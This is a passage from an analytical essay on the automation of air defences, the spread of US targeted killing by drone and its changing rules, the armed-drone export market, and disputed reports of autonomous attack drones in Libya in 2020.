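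Weapons that fired by themselves came later, in peacetime. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles that flew low over the water, and navies concluded that their crews could not react in time. The United States responded with Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, which entered service in 1980. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without further orders. The Soviet AK-630M became operational in 1979 and the French Crotale missile system in 1978. Three countries with different recent wars fielded similar weapons within three years, so the missile they all feared explains these weapons better than any one war does. Bode and Watts likewise date the weakening of human control to the arrival of supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles. Aegis, the American system that links a warship's radars, computers and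 missiles, also began development in the 1970s, and its crews can run it in automatic mode in some circumstances.

The war still had some influence. The V-1 was an early cruise missile, so the threat that drove later automation was partly a wartime invention. Mindell's account starts in 1916, with naval gunnery and the Sperry company's instruments, so automatic aiming was already being developed before 1939 and the war sped it up. Sandys also kept a wartime opinion in peacetime, as Henry Stimson did in Higgs's example. In 1944 he had championed the guns, although fighters destroyed more V-1s than guns did during the main offensive. As defence minister in 1957 he proposed phasing out fighters in favour of guided missiles. Seeing the gun belt take over a job from pilots may have influenced him, but nobody can show that it caused the decision, and ballistic missiles were reason enough for a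 review.

### Patriot before 2003

A later war had a much clearer effect on Patriot, an army missile system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Patriot and other air defence systems. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where a mistake would have mattered little compared with letting a nuclear missile through. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and airliners. Hawley's early studies found that its software handled unusual or ambiguous situations too badly for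 those conditions. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step of the interception, so Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no disaster, and the army was very pleased with the result. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that crews would trust the system too much and lose the skill to correct it. The army kept relying on automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience.

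This sequence looks like a ratchet. The automatic mode existed before the war, but the instructions ruled out its use. An emergency made it necessary against one kind of target, and afterwards the army treated it as normal and dropped some of the human skill that had been a safeguard.

### Supervisors with seconds to act

To find out whether Patriot was typical, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have used. Eleven are close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six mainly intercept ballistic missiles. The catalogue draws on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' publications, research institutes and the press. For each system it describes the upgrades and the tasks that the machine can do alone. Where published, it also gives how quickly the system can go from detecting a target to firing and how many targets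 it can handle at once, which serve as rough stand-ins for human control.

Five of the close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, respond in about six seconds. The much longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Automation mostly arrived through a long series of software updates, none of which looked like a decision to hand over control.

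Bode and Watts argue from this that operators have turned from controllers into supervisors. On an ordinary day they have almost nothing to do, which makes it difficult to stay alert. When the system goes wrong their job becomes too hard, because they have to notice, understand why and step in within seconds, after months of leaving the analysis to the machine. A rule that a person must approve each attack then becomes, in practice, a brief chance to veto it. Bode and Watts treat this as an example of the procedural norms that Bode had described with Huelss. They want treaty law to guarantee operators the understanding and information that Article 36 called for, and the means to question what the system proposes.

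The catalogue is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how crews use them. Six seconds is the machine's fastest reaction time, and a crew that has watched an aircraft approach for several minutes has had much longer to decide. The rules under which crews operate are mostly secret, and an automatic mode may stay switched off. Manufacturers also have reason to exaggerate. The catalogue acknowledges most of these limits and calls its entries indicative. Since nobody measured how long crews deliberated in 1980, the long decline is inferred from the upgrades. Some upgrades also help the operator. The Crotale now has an infrared camera that can show whether a blip is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which radar alone could not do.

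### Five shootdowns

The stronger part of the study is its account of what happened when air defence crews shot down the wrong aircraft. The five cases varied widely in how much automation they involved.

| Aircraft | System | Killed | Who or what fired | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | 290 | Crew, on the captain's decision | The computer changed the aircraft's track number |
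| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | 2 | Crew | Software labelled the jet a missile |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 | Patriot | 1 | The system, in automatic mode | Software followed a missile that did not exist, then launched |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Crew of a single launch vehicle, mode unknown | None shown |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | Crew, probably in manual mode | None shown |

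The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Four minutes after it appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire. He had heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, but the ship's display showed it climbing. One likely reason for the error is that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got the wrong aircraft. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed stress, among other things.

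A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had no Aegis but received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The *Sides* was not in the gun battle, so the comparison does not show that less automation produced better judgement. The *Vincennes* was also the first Aegis cruiser to see combat, and several senior crew members were uncomfortable with its computers. People made the decision to shoot down Iran Air 655, killing its passengers, and a confusing computer system contributed to their mistake.

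Patriot's software had much more to do with the deaths in 2003. In March it classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the British inquiry noted that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The human in the loop was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training, who approved what the screen showed.

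After that the army kept Patriot in automatic mode but told its units to leave the launchers on standby, so that a commander could check a target before firing. On 2 April interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes he only meant to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires without a further order, and one did. There was no missile to hit, so the interceptor searched with its own radar and found an F-18. This is the only one of the five cases in which the machine took the final step against a target that nobody had chosen. The precaution failed because someone either did not know or forgot which mode the system was in.

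The evidence for automation in the two later cases is weak. A Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines 17 over eastern Ukraine. The launch vehicle was in a field in territory that pro-Russian separatists held, apparently without the radar and command vehicles that normally go with it. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder. The crew probably thought they were shooting at a Ukrainian military transport. Bode and Watts mention the possibility of an automatic mode but have no direct evidence for it. A crew with a lone launcher, a radar blip at 33,000 feet and no link to civilian air traffic control would have been dangerous even with entirely manual equipment.

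Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, and Iranian units had been warned that cruise missiles were coming. According to the commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was more likely in manual mode, since its software was unlikely to classify an airliner as a cruise missile. Iranian investigators later said the crew had failed to realign the radar after moving the vehicle, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. In both cases the government had also left the airspace open to civilian traffic, which was probably the more important mistake.

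The five cases support part of the argument in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Operators without enough time or outside information make terrible decisions, and some of these crews were in the loop by any definition. But only the Patriot case shows automation taking over the judgement itself. The study also started from disasters, so it can't show how often crews correctly override a machine, and those occasions are seldom reported.

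### What the US Army changed

The two friendly aircraft were among only 11 targets that Patriot engaged in 2003, a rate that the army called unacceptable. The Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley says the order took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get approval before firing at a ballistic missile.

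The army then asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. The officers who ran the army's own inquiry also read his 1992 paper, and by Hawley's own account one of them told him that it had predicted everything. The army accepted that the system could be wrong and added a further check before launch. Instructors began to use situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question how the software had classified a target.

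By 2017, according to Hawley, these reforms had stalled. Courses were not much longer, and instructors had mostly added the new material to the old syllabus. Hawley's colleagues had recommended training with hard cases instead of rote drills, but the army had not adopted it. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became highly skilled. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

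A legal requirement for a human decision made little difference. A law of the late 1980s forbids the government to develop strategic defences that could fire on ballistic missiles without an "affirmative human decision". The law covers missiles early in their flight, which Patriot does not attack, but Hawley says that Patriot has worked under a similar rule of "positive human control". Nobody ever defined the phrase, and he found that developers considered the rule satisfied as long as anyone was at the console.

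### The case for automatic defence

Some firm opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted some automatic air defences. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, seemed to stay under meaningful human control. Both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings and aim at munitions and not people, and a person can override them.

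This describes a ship's gun well. Phalanx protects a small patch of sea around the ship, and little that flies into it at high speed is harmless. None of the five shootdowns involved a close-in gun. The description fits Patriot, Aegis and Buk much less well, because they reach far enough to hit passing aircraft that pose no threat, and their targets include crewed aircraft. The Tor has a short range, but the one that fired was near an international airport. The size of the area a weapon covers and what else flies there seem to matter more than whether it has an automatic mode.

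The case for automatic air defence also rests on the lives it saved, which are harder to count than lives lost. Alexander's figures allow a rough estimate for 1944. The 3,531 V-1s that got past Britain's defences killed 6,184 people, an average of about 1.75 each. At that rate, the 1,878 V-1s destroyed by guns would have killed about 3,300 more people if nothing else had stopped them. The true figure is probably lower, because fighters would have shot some down and others would have crashed in fields, but it is still large.

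According to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel in 1991, but a congressional report put the true rate below 9%. If the report is right, the army based its confidence in Patriot's automatic mode on interceptions that mostly did not happen.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, a year before the *Vincennes* fired on the airliner, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx gun was in standby. The navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first, which was part of the background to the shooting down of Iran Air 655. An automatic anti-missile gun might have protected the *Stark* without endangering any airliner, which is a good reason to automate a ship's last defence while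 leaving people to decide about aircraft.

Hawley also accepts automatic defence, because he thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles would overwhelm human operators and that too much interference from them would make things worse. He asks for users who recognise that the system can fail, crews with real expertise, and a development process that lets engineers change the design when tests show a problem.

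### The readings

For each reading, the table shows who chooses the target and gives the order to fire. Patriot has its own column because the Gulf War changed how crews used it. Its later reading is twelve years after that war, when the 2003 war showed how the army was using it.

| | Guns and radar, Second World War | Patriot, Gulf War of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Crews choose each target, aim and set fuzes | Instructions rule out the automatic mode |
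| Wartime peak | Machines aim and time the burst, but crews choose each target and order fire | Automatic mode against ballistic missiles |
| Ten years after, or the nearest evidence | 1955: automatic aiming is standard, and people still order fire | 2003: automatic mode in regular use, with less experienced crews |
| Threat at that time | High and rising, from Soviet bombers | Iraqi missiles again |
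| What tightened control | Nothing needed to, since crews still gave the order | Two friendly aircraft shot down |
| Latest reading | 2020: automatic modes on ships and land systems in many countries | 2017: Air Force approval still required, training partly reformed |

The retained share for automatic aiming after 1945 was near one, though the pre-war trend would probably have brought much of it anyway. The order to fire has no retained share because crews kept that decision throughout the war. Machines took it over after 1970, in response to missiles. For Patriot, the share in 2003 was one or slightly more, since the automatic mode was still in use and crews had become less able to supervise it. The missile threat remained, so the army may have kept the automatic mode only to prepare for more Scud attacks, but that doesn't explain why it cut training.

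Human control returned after the shootdowns mainly because another service had the power to insist on it. After the deaths on Iran Air 655, the US Navy spent seven years on research and clearer displays but did not change the captain's authority to fire. Patriot missiles killed British and American aircrew, and the Air Force, whose pilots fly over Patriot batteries, stopped the launches within days. The Air Force's rule applies before launch and does not depend on an operator being alert. It was still in force in 2017, even though it made Patriot less useful against the missiles that were the reason for the automatic mode.

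## Armed drones, 2001 to 2026

On an American Predator or Reaper drone, people make the decisions that Patriot's software took over in 2003. A pilot and a sensor operator, often at a base in Nevada, follow the target on video and launch the missile themselves. They may watch for hours, and they can hold fire if a child walks into view. They have far more time and information than an air defence crew with ten seconds to decide. Even so, two changes since 2001 have lasted. The United States now openly kills chosen individuals in countries where it has declared no war, and armed drones have spread from a handful of countries to more than fifty.

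### From criticism to practice

In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the American ambassador to Israel, called Israel's killings of suspected Palestinian militants extrajudicial and said that his government did not support them. President Gerald Ford had forbidden US government employees to take part in political assassination after the Church Committee exposed CIA plots against Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders, and Ronald Reagan's 1981 version of the order is still in force. Neither president defined assassination, and in 1989 a legal memorandum for the US Army concluded that killing someone who posed an immediate threat to Americans was not assassination. The American ban was therefore narrower than Indyk's words suggested.

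The Predator began as a surveillance aircraft. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes for years, officials wanted missiles on it because a crew could find a target, show live video to lawyers, and wait until no bystanders were near. According to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list from the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, the first successful test of an armed Predator took place in early 2001 and the first strike in Afghanistan that November. In November 2002, sixteen months after Indyk's statement, the CIA used one in Yemen for the first American targeted killing by drone. A targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in custody.

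Bode and Huelss argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (2021) that having drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. Drones are probably only part of the explanation. Israel mostly used helicopters for targeted killings in 2001, and the September 11 attacks would have given the United States a motive even without drones. But raids put soldiers at risk and fighter jets cannot circle over a village all day, so the United States could hardly have kept up the killings for two decades without drones.

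### Strikes and civilian deaths

Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were the main places where the United States used drones outside its declared wars. Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017) counts 57 strikes there under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, mostly by drones. New America, a Washington think tank that also works from published reports, arrives at lower totals. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) sets them out by year:

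| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | All three | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 57 | 98 to 108 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 | 18 to 25 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 88 | 53 to 67 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 106 | 20 to 21 |
| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 53 | 20 to 26 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 42 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 39 | 2 |
| 2016, to 9 June | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 | 0 to 3 |

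Drones carried out about 95% of these strikes, but not the worst one. In December 2009, commanders who thought they were attacking al-Qaeda in Yemen hit a tribe with cluster munitions and killed 55 people, including 21 children, by the Bureau's account. New America's figures imply 31 to 38 civilian deaths per 100 strikes in 2010 to 2012, and 6 to 9 from 2014 to the middle of 2016.

The government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, far fewer than the 380 to 801 the Bureau counted over the same years. Zenko, in *Obama's Final Drone Strike Data*, puts the total for both of Obama's terms at 324 civilians among 3,797 dead. The government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, but nobody could check its findings because it did not publish them strike by strike. Independent counts also have gaps. The US military said it carried out at least 120 strikes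 in Yemen in 2017, but New America found reports of only 48 operations there.

Hours of surveillance did not always prevent mistakes. In August 2021, as American troops were leaving Kabul, a Reaper crew and its commanders followed the car of a man who worked for an American aid group for about eight hours, wrongly concluded that he was carrying a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

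### Four sets of rules

Government lawyers justified the strikes partly under Congress's September 2001 authorisation of force against those responsible for the 9/11 attacks, which they took to cover al-Qaeda's allies in other countries. They also argued that the president could act in self-defence against an imminent threat, and they read "imminent" broadly enough to include people who were not about to attack on any particular day.

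Obama's advisers began writing down limits in 2012, partly because they feared Mitt Romney would win the election and inherit a programme without any. The rules came out in May 2013. Outside areas of active hostilities, the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and there had to be near certainty that no civilian would die. The rules limited policy, but Obama kept the legal claims. In November 2016, in his last weeks in office, his administration widened those claims by declaring the Somali group al-Shabaab an "associated force" of al-Qaeda, which made all its members targets.

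In 2017 Donald Trump replaced the rules, dropping the requirement of an imminent threat and letting commanders approve strikes that had needed approval from senior officials in Washington. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* notes that the new text no longer mentioned areas outside active hostilities, which made it even less clear which legal limits applied where. In October 2022 Joe Biden largely restored the 2013 standard. According to Kokotakis (2023), his memorandum required drone operators to have the president's permission and near certainty of no civilian harm everywhere except Iraq and Syria. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) confirms that Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and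 airstrikes* reports that commanders can again authorise strikes away from conventional battlefields, and against a wider range of people.

| Year | Rules in force | Strikes | Legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None published | 106 in the three countries | The 2001 law and self-defence |
| 2015 | Obama's limits | 39 in the three countries | The same |
| 2017 | Obama's limits, then Trump's looser rules | At least 120 in Yemen and 38 in Somalia | The same, now including al-Shabaab |
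| 2024 | Biden's limits | 10 in Somalia | The same |
| 2025 | Trump's 2017 rules | 124 in Somalia, plus attacks on boats | The president's own constitutional powers |

Strike numbers fell by almost two thirds between 2012 and 2015, but the legal claims did not change. The fall in Pakistan began in 2011, two years before Obama's rules, so the rules cannot have caused all of it. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) gives three other reasons. The number of American soldiers to protect in Afghanistan had dropped from about 100,000 to 15,000, Pakistan's army had driven many militants out, and much of al-Qaeda's network there was dead or had left for Syria. Under Trump's looser rules, strikes in Pakistan stayed rare and then stopped in 2018, while those in Somalia rose every year to 2019. New America attributes this difference mainly to local conditions, although Trump had also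 relaxed the rules for parts of Yemen and Somalia early in 2017.

The jump in 2025 is harder to explain by conditions on the ground. The military's own count rose twelvefold between the two years, according to Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) extends the figures to the end of November 2026. Biden ordered 48 strikes in four years, according to the Long War Journal (2026). Al-Shabaab was a serious threat to Somalia's government under both presidents, so most of the increase probably resulted from a decision in Washington. The military also stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders know less about that year's strikes than about the far smaller number in 2015.

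The government has also changed its legal justification for these strikes, most of which it had tied for more than twenty years to the law Congress passed in 2001. In its 2026 report, the White House cites that law only for detention at Guantanamo Bay, and bases the year's strikes in Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Surveillance moved the other way, from a secret presidential programme to a statute that Congress could let lapse. Congress cannot let the president's Article II powers lapse in the same way.

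The boat attacks depend entirely on the new claim. Since September 2025 the United States has killed at least 246 people in 73 disclosed attacks on vessels it accused of carrying drugs, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), which cites the Associated Press for the death toll. IBTimes UK's *Inside Donald Trump's 'Legacy'* reports that Human Rights Watch concluded the attacks were extrajudicial executions because no armed conflict existed. "Extrajudicial executions" is almost the same term Indyk had used about Israel.

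No president put his limits on drone strikes into law, and Congress didn't ask for it. When Trump first took office, Zenko pointed out that most of Obama's reforms were voluntary or were guidelines that a successor could ignore fairly easily. He added that members of Congress, with few exceptions, had been the strikes' biggest supporters.

### What happened to the ban on assassination

Scholars disagree about whether the ban on assassination is dying. In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta argue that it is eroding. They wrote days after American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the first time either country had directly killed a sitting head of state. They say the ban weakened because killing became routine, helped by the change of name from assassination to targeted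 killing, and because governments stretched the law of self-defence to cover it while other states mostly kept quiet.

Duroy and Trenta note that during the Cold War the United States hid its plots against Castro. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, officials first claimed that an attack was imminent, then said that he had American blood on his hands. Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement that did not mention the killing. In 2022 Biden's administration announced the death of al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as justice delivered, with no legal argument. Duroy and Trenta reason that a government that hides a killing, or offers a legal excuse for it, still concedes that the act needs an excuse. By 2026 two governments were neither hiding such killings nor offering legal excuses for them. As late as 2022 some scholars wrongly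 expected the damage to stay confined to killings of people outside government, such as terrorists.

The strikes that killed Khamenei also opened the war. A reader objected that he died in an armed conflict, where the laws of war may allow attacks on an enemy's commander. This is reasonable as a point about those laws, which apply to each attack regardless of who started the fighting. But accepting the argument would let any government make an assassination lawful by attacking on a larger scale.

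Other scholars think "erosion" is the wrong word because it assumes that the ban on assassination was once solid. On their view, the ban has always combined two conflicting ideas. Respect for sovereignty protects rulers whatever they have done, while the liberal belief that individuals are responsible for their acts makes killing one guilty man look better than bombing his country. There is some historical support for this view. *State Practice in Assassination*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, describes assassination as an accepted practice in the ancient world that states were condemning by the seventeenth century. The justifications for killing Soleimani and al-Zawahiri also fit, since both rested on the man's guilt.

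Some scholars think the norm against assassination is contested but survives because related rules support it. Even Duroy and Trenta accept that killing a state official outside an armed conflict still breaches the ban on the use of force, and note that many states denounce assassination when they are the victims. Russia denies having poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, and India denies ordering the killing of a Sikh activist in Canada in 2023, which neither would need to do if everyone accepted such acts.

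But a norm can survive in this sense without being a taboo. Romaniuk and Grice's *Norm Contestation, Political Assassinations, and Targeted Killings* draws on the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who holds that people under a taboo do not consider breaking it, because the idea is alien to them. American officials were considering assassinations in the 1960s, so by this test the ban on assassination was weaker than the ban on gas well before anyone armed a Predator. The erosion and friction accounts mostly disagree about whether the norm can recover. If respect for sovereignty and the wish to punish have always competed, the balance could shift back towards sovereignty after a killing that goes badly wrong. The evidence since 2020 favours erosion for the United States and Israel, but there is much less evidence about other countries.

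### The market

The United States was much more cautious about selling armed drones than about using them. In 1987 it had helped found the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of delivery systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its strictest category covers missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to apply a strong presumption against exporting them. The Reaper falls into this category, although it was not meant to carry nuclear weapons.

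For years Britain was the only foreign customer for armed American drones. Judging by the entries in Drone Wars UK's list, only six countries, all NATO members, got their first armed drones from the United States: Britain, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. China, which does not belong to the regime, had supplied armed drones to Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Jordan by 2016. Israel, another early user, has sold more quietly. Germany's first armed drones were Israeli Heron TPs, and Russia apparently arms a drone that it developed from an Israeli reconnaissance model.

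Turkey asked for American armed drones, failed to get them, and built its own. Its Bayraktar TB2 entered service in 2016. Turkey is a member of the regime, but the strict category never applied to the TB2 because it carries only about 150 kilograms. Azerbaijan's use of the drone against Armenian forces in 2020 helped attract buyers. Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

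#### How many states have them

The group's counts rise steeply, but it switched from counting states that had used armed drones to counting states that possess them. All the counts exclude the small one-way attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use in large numbers.

| Date | States | What the group counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | Users of armed drones: the United States, Britain and Israel |
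| 2018 | 12 | Users of armed drones |
| About 2025 | 48 | Operators of large armed drones |
| November 2026 | 54 | States on the list of operators |

The first two figures come from Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018), and the third from a reprint in Salisbury CND's *Armed Drone Proliferation*. A few of the 54 states are doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its drones, and Turkey says that those in Somalia are its own. Other researchers were stricter. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) could confirm only 12 states with armed drones in March 2020, and Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted 18 through 2019 in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* Even measured from 18, the number of states has tripled in about seven years.

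#### Did American restraint slow the spread?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (2014), which Zenko wrote with the political scientist Sarah Kreps, urged the United States to sell advanced armed drones only to countries that committed to basic human rights, and to set an example in its own strikes. *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that American restraint in adhering to the missile regime had given rise to competition from China and Turkey and reduced Washington's influence over how the drones spread. Of the 69 sales of armed drones that the three countries had made since 2018, Turkey made about 45 (65%), China about 18 (26%) and the United States about 6 (8%).

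In July 2020, the Trump administration decided on its own to treat slower drones as a less sensitive category. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020), the change followed years of lobbying by manufacturers. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones afterwards. Washington approved a sale of Reapers to the United Arab Emirates later in 2020, but Biden paused it, and by September 2022 Turkey had reportedly delivered 20 TB2 drones to the Emirates.

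Price explains many of these sales better than the missile regime does. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight American SeaGuardians, about €240 million each. The comparison is rough because the packages differ. But Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo would never have bought Reapers, and their alternative to a Turkish drone was, at best, a Chinese one.

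In the Middle East, American restraint seems mainly to have changed the seller, as several governments that wanted American drones bought Chinese ones within a few years. Some got worse equipment. Jordan was so unhappy with its Chinese drones that it put them up for sale, and by 2019 crashes and poor maintenance had left Iraq with only one that worked. Restraint also affected who bought drones. In *Who's prone to drone?*, which covers 1994 to 2019, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to seek and obtain armed drones after 2010, once China was selling them.

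American refusals to sell armed drones therefore probably delayed their spread for about a decade, while Israel was the only other maker of proven models, but did little once China and Turkey had drones to sell. Nobody can say what the count would be if the United States had sold freely from 2005, though it might well have risen sooner. The proposal in the 2014 report was also never fully tried, because Washington limited its sales but not its strikes.

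The United States has now mostly stopped refusing to export large drones. In September 2025 it began treating them like fighter jets instead of missiles. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025), this opened the way for buyers such as the United Arab Emirates. In Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, an unnamed official says the aim is to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. This is the two-country ratchet that Hall and Yonk describe. The change has brought little visible gain so far. In November 2026 Drone Wars UK still described the Emirates as pressing Washington for the aircraft.

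Many of the new owners use the drones at home. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* found that 15 countries had carried out strikes inside their own borders, more than had struck other states. Nigeria's armed forces killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival in December 2023. Local and human rights groups say that an air force strike killed at least 100 more near the village of Jilli in April 2026. Pakistan, where the American strikes ended in 2018, now runs its own drone campaign, according to a New York Times report cited in New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025).

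### The readings

The ten-year reading for the war on terror is not due until 2031, so the table uses 2024 and December 2026 instead.

| | Norm on targeted killing | American strike policy | Market for armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Washington criticises Israel and bans assassination by its own officials | No armed drones in service | No exports |
| Wartime peak | Possibly still to come | At least 120 strikes in Yemen and 38 in Somalia in 2017 | Still growing |
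| 2024 | Washington claims the right to strike al-Qaeda's allies abroad and seldom uses it | President's approval needed, 10 strikes in Somalia | More than 40 states |
| Threat at that time | Al-Qaeda weaker, al-Shabaab still strong | The same | Insurgencies and hostile neighbours of the buyers |
| What tightened control | Nothing lasting | Presidents' own rules, and fewer targets | Supplier restraint, until others could sell |
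| December 2026 | Two governments have openly killed a head of state | The looser 2017 rules, with over 100 strikes a year in Somalia | 54 states |

The market's retained share is at least one, since the number of owners is still rising and hardly any have given up their drones. There is no figure for the norm, but American legal claims have only grown, and they were not withdrawn whenever strikes fell.

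Strike counts support contradictory answers. In Pakistan, strikes rose from zero to a peak in 2010 and fell back to zero after 2018, so the retained share there is zero. In Somalia, strikes first peaked at 63 in 2019, according to Common Dreams, which cites DeCamp. The 10 strikes in 2024 gave a retained share of 10/63, or 0.16, and a researcher using only that figure would have concluded that the practice had mostly ended. In 2025 there were 124 strikes, a share of 124/63, or almost 2. Between those two counts, a new president had cancelled a memorandum, while the aircraft, crews and legal claims had remained in place.

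## Autonomous targeting in the wars of 2020 to 2026

American drone crews could follow a car for eight hours because nobody was shooting at the aircraft or jamming its link to Nevada. Most armies that have fought since 2020 have faced enemies who could do both, and reports of drones that choose their own targets have multiplied. A few can count as confirmed because both sides, or outsiders who examined the evidence, support them. Others rest on the word of one army or of a company that sells the weapon, and some are disputed. The confirmed evidence shows that software now steers many attacks in their last seconds and sorts many targets before a person looks at them, but no case of a machine choosing whom to kill has been confirmed.

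### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, began driving back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had spent a year trying to capture Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys during the retreat. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish-made quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

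Many newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had decided to kill a person, but the panel's wording was more cautious. Its "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone hit the convoys, and a weapon that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one that day. Bode takes the report to mean that the drones attacked without human supervision, which is a natural reading but goes further than the panel's evidence.

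STM replied that an operator carries out the whole mission. But before the UN report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a defence news site had mentioned facial recognition. STM had reason to exaggerate what its drone could do alone when it was looking for buyers, and to play it down once it was accused of building a killer robot. The report remains disputed because neither description establishes what happened in Libya.

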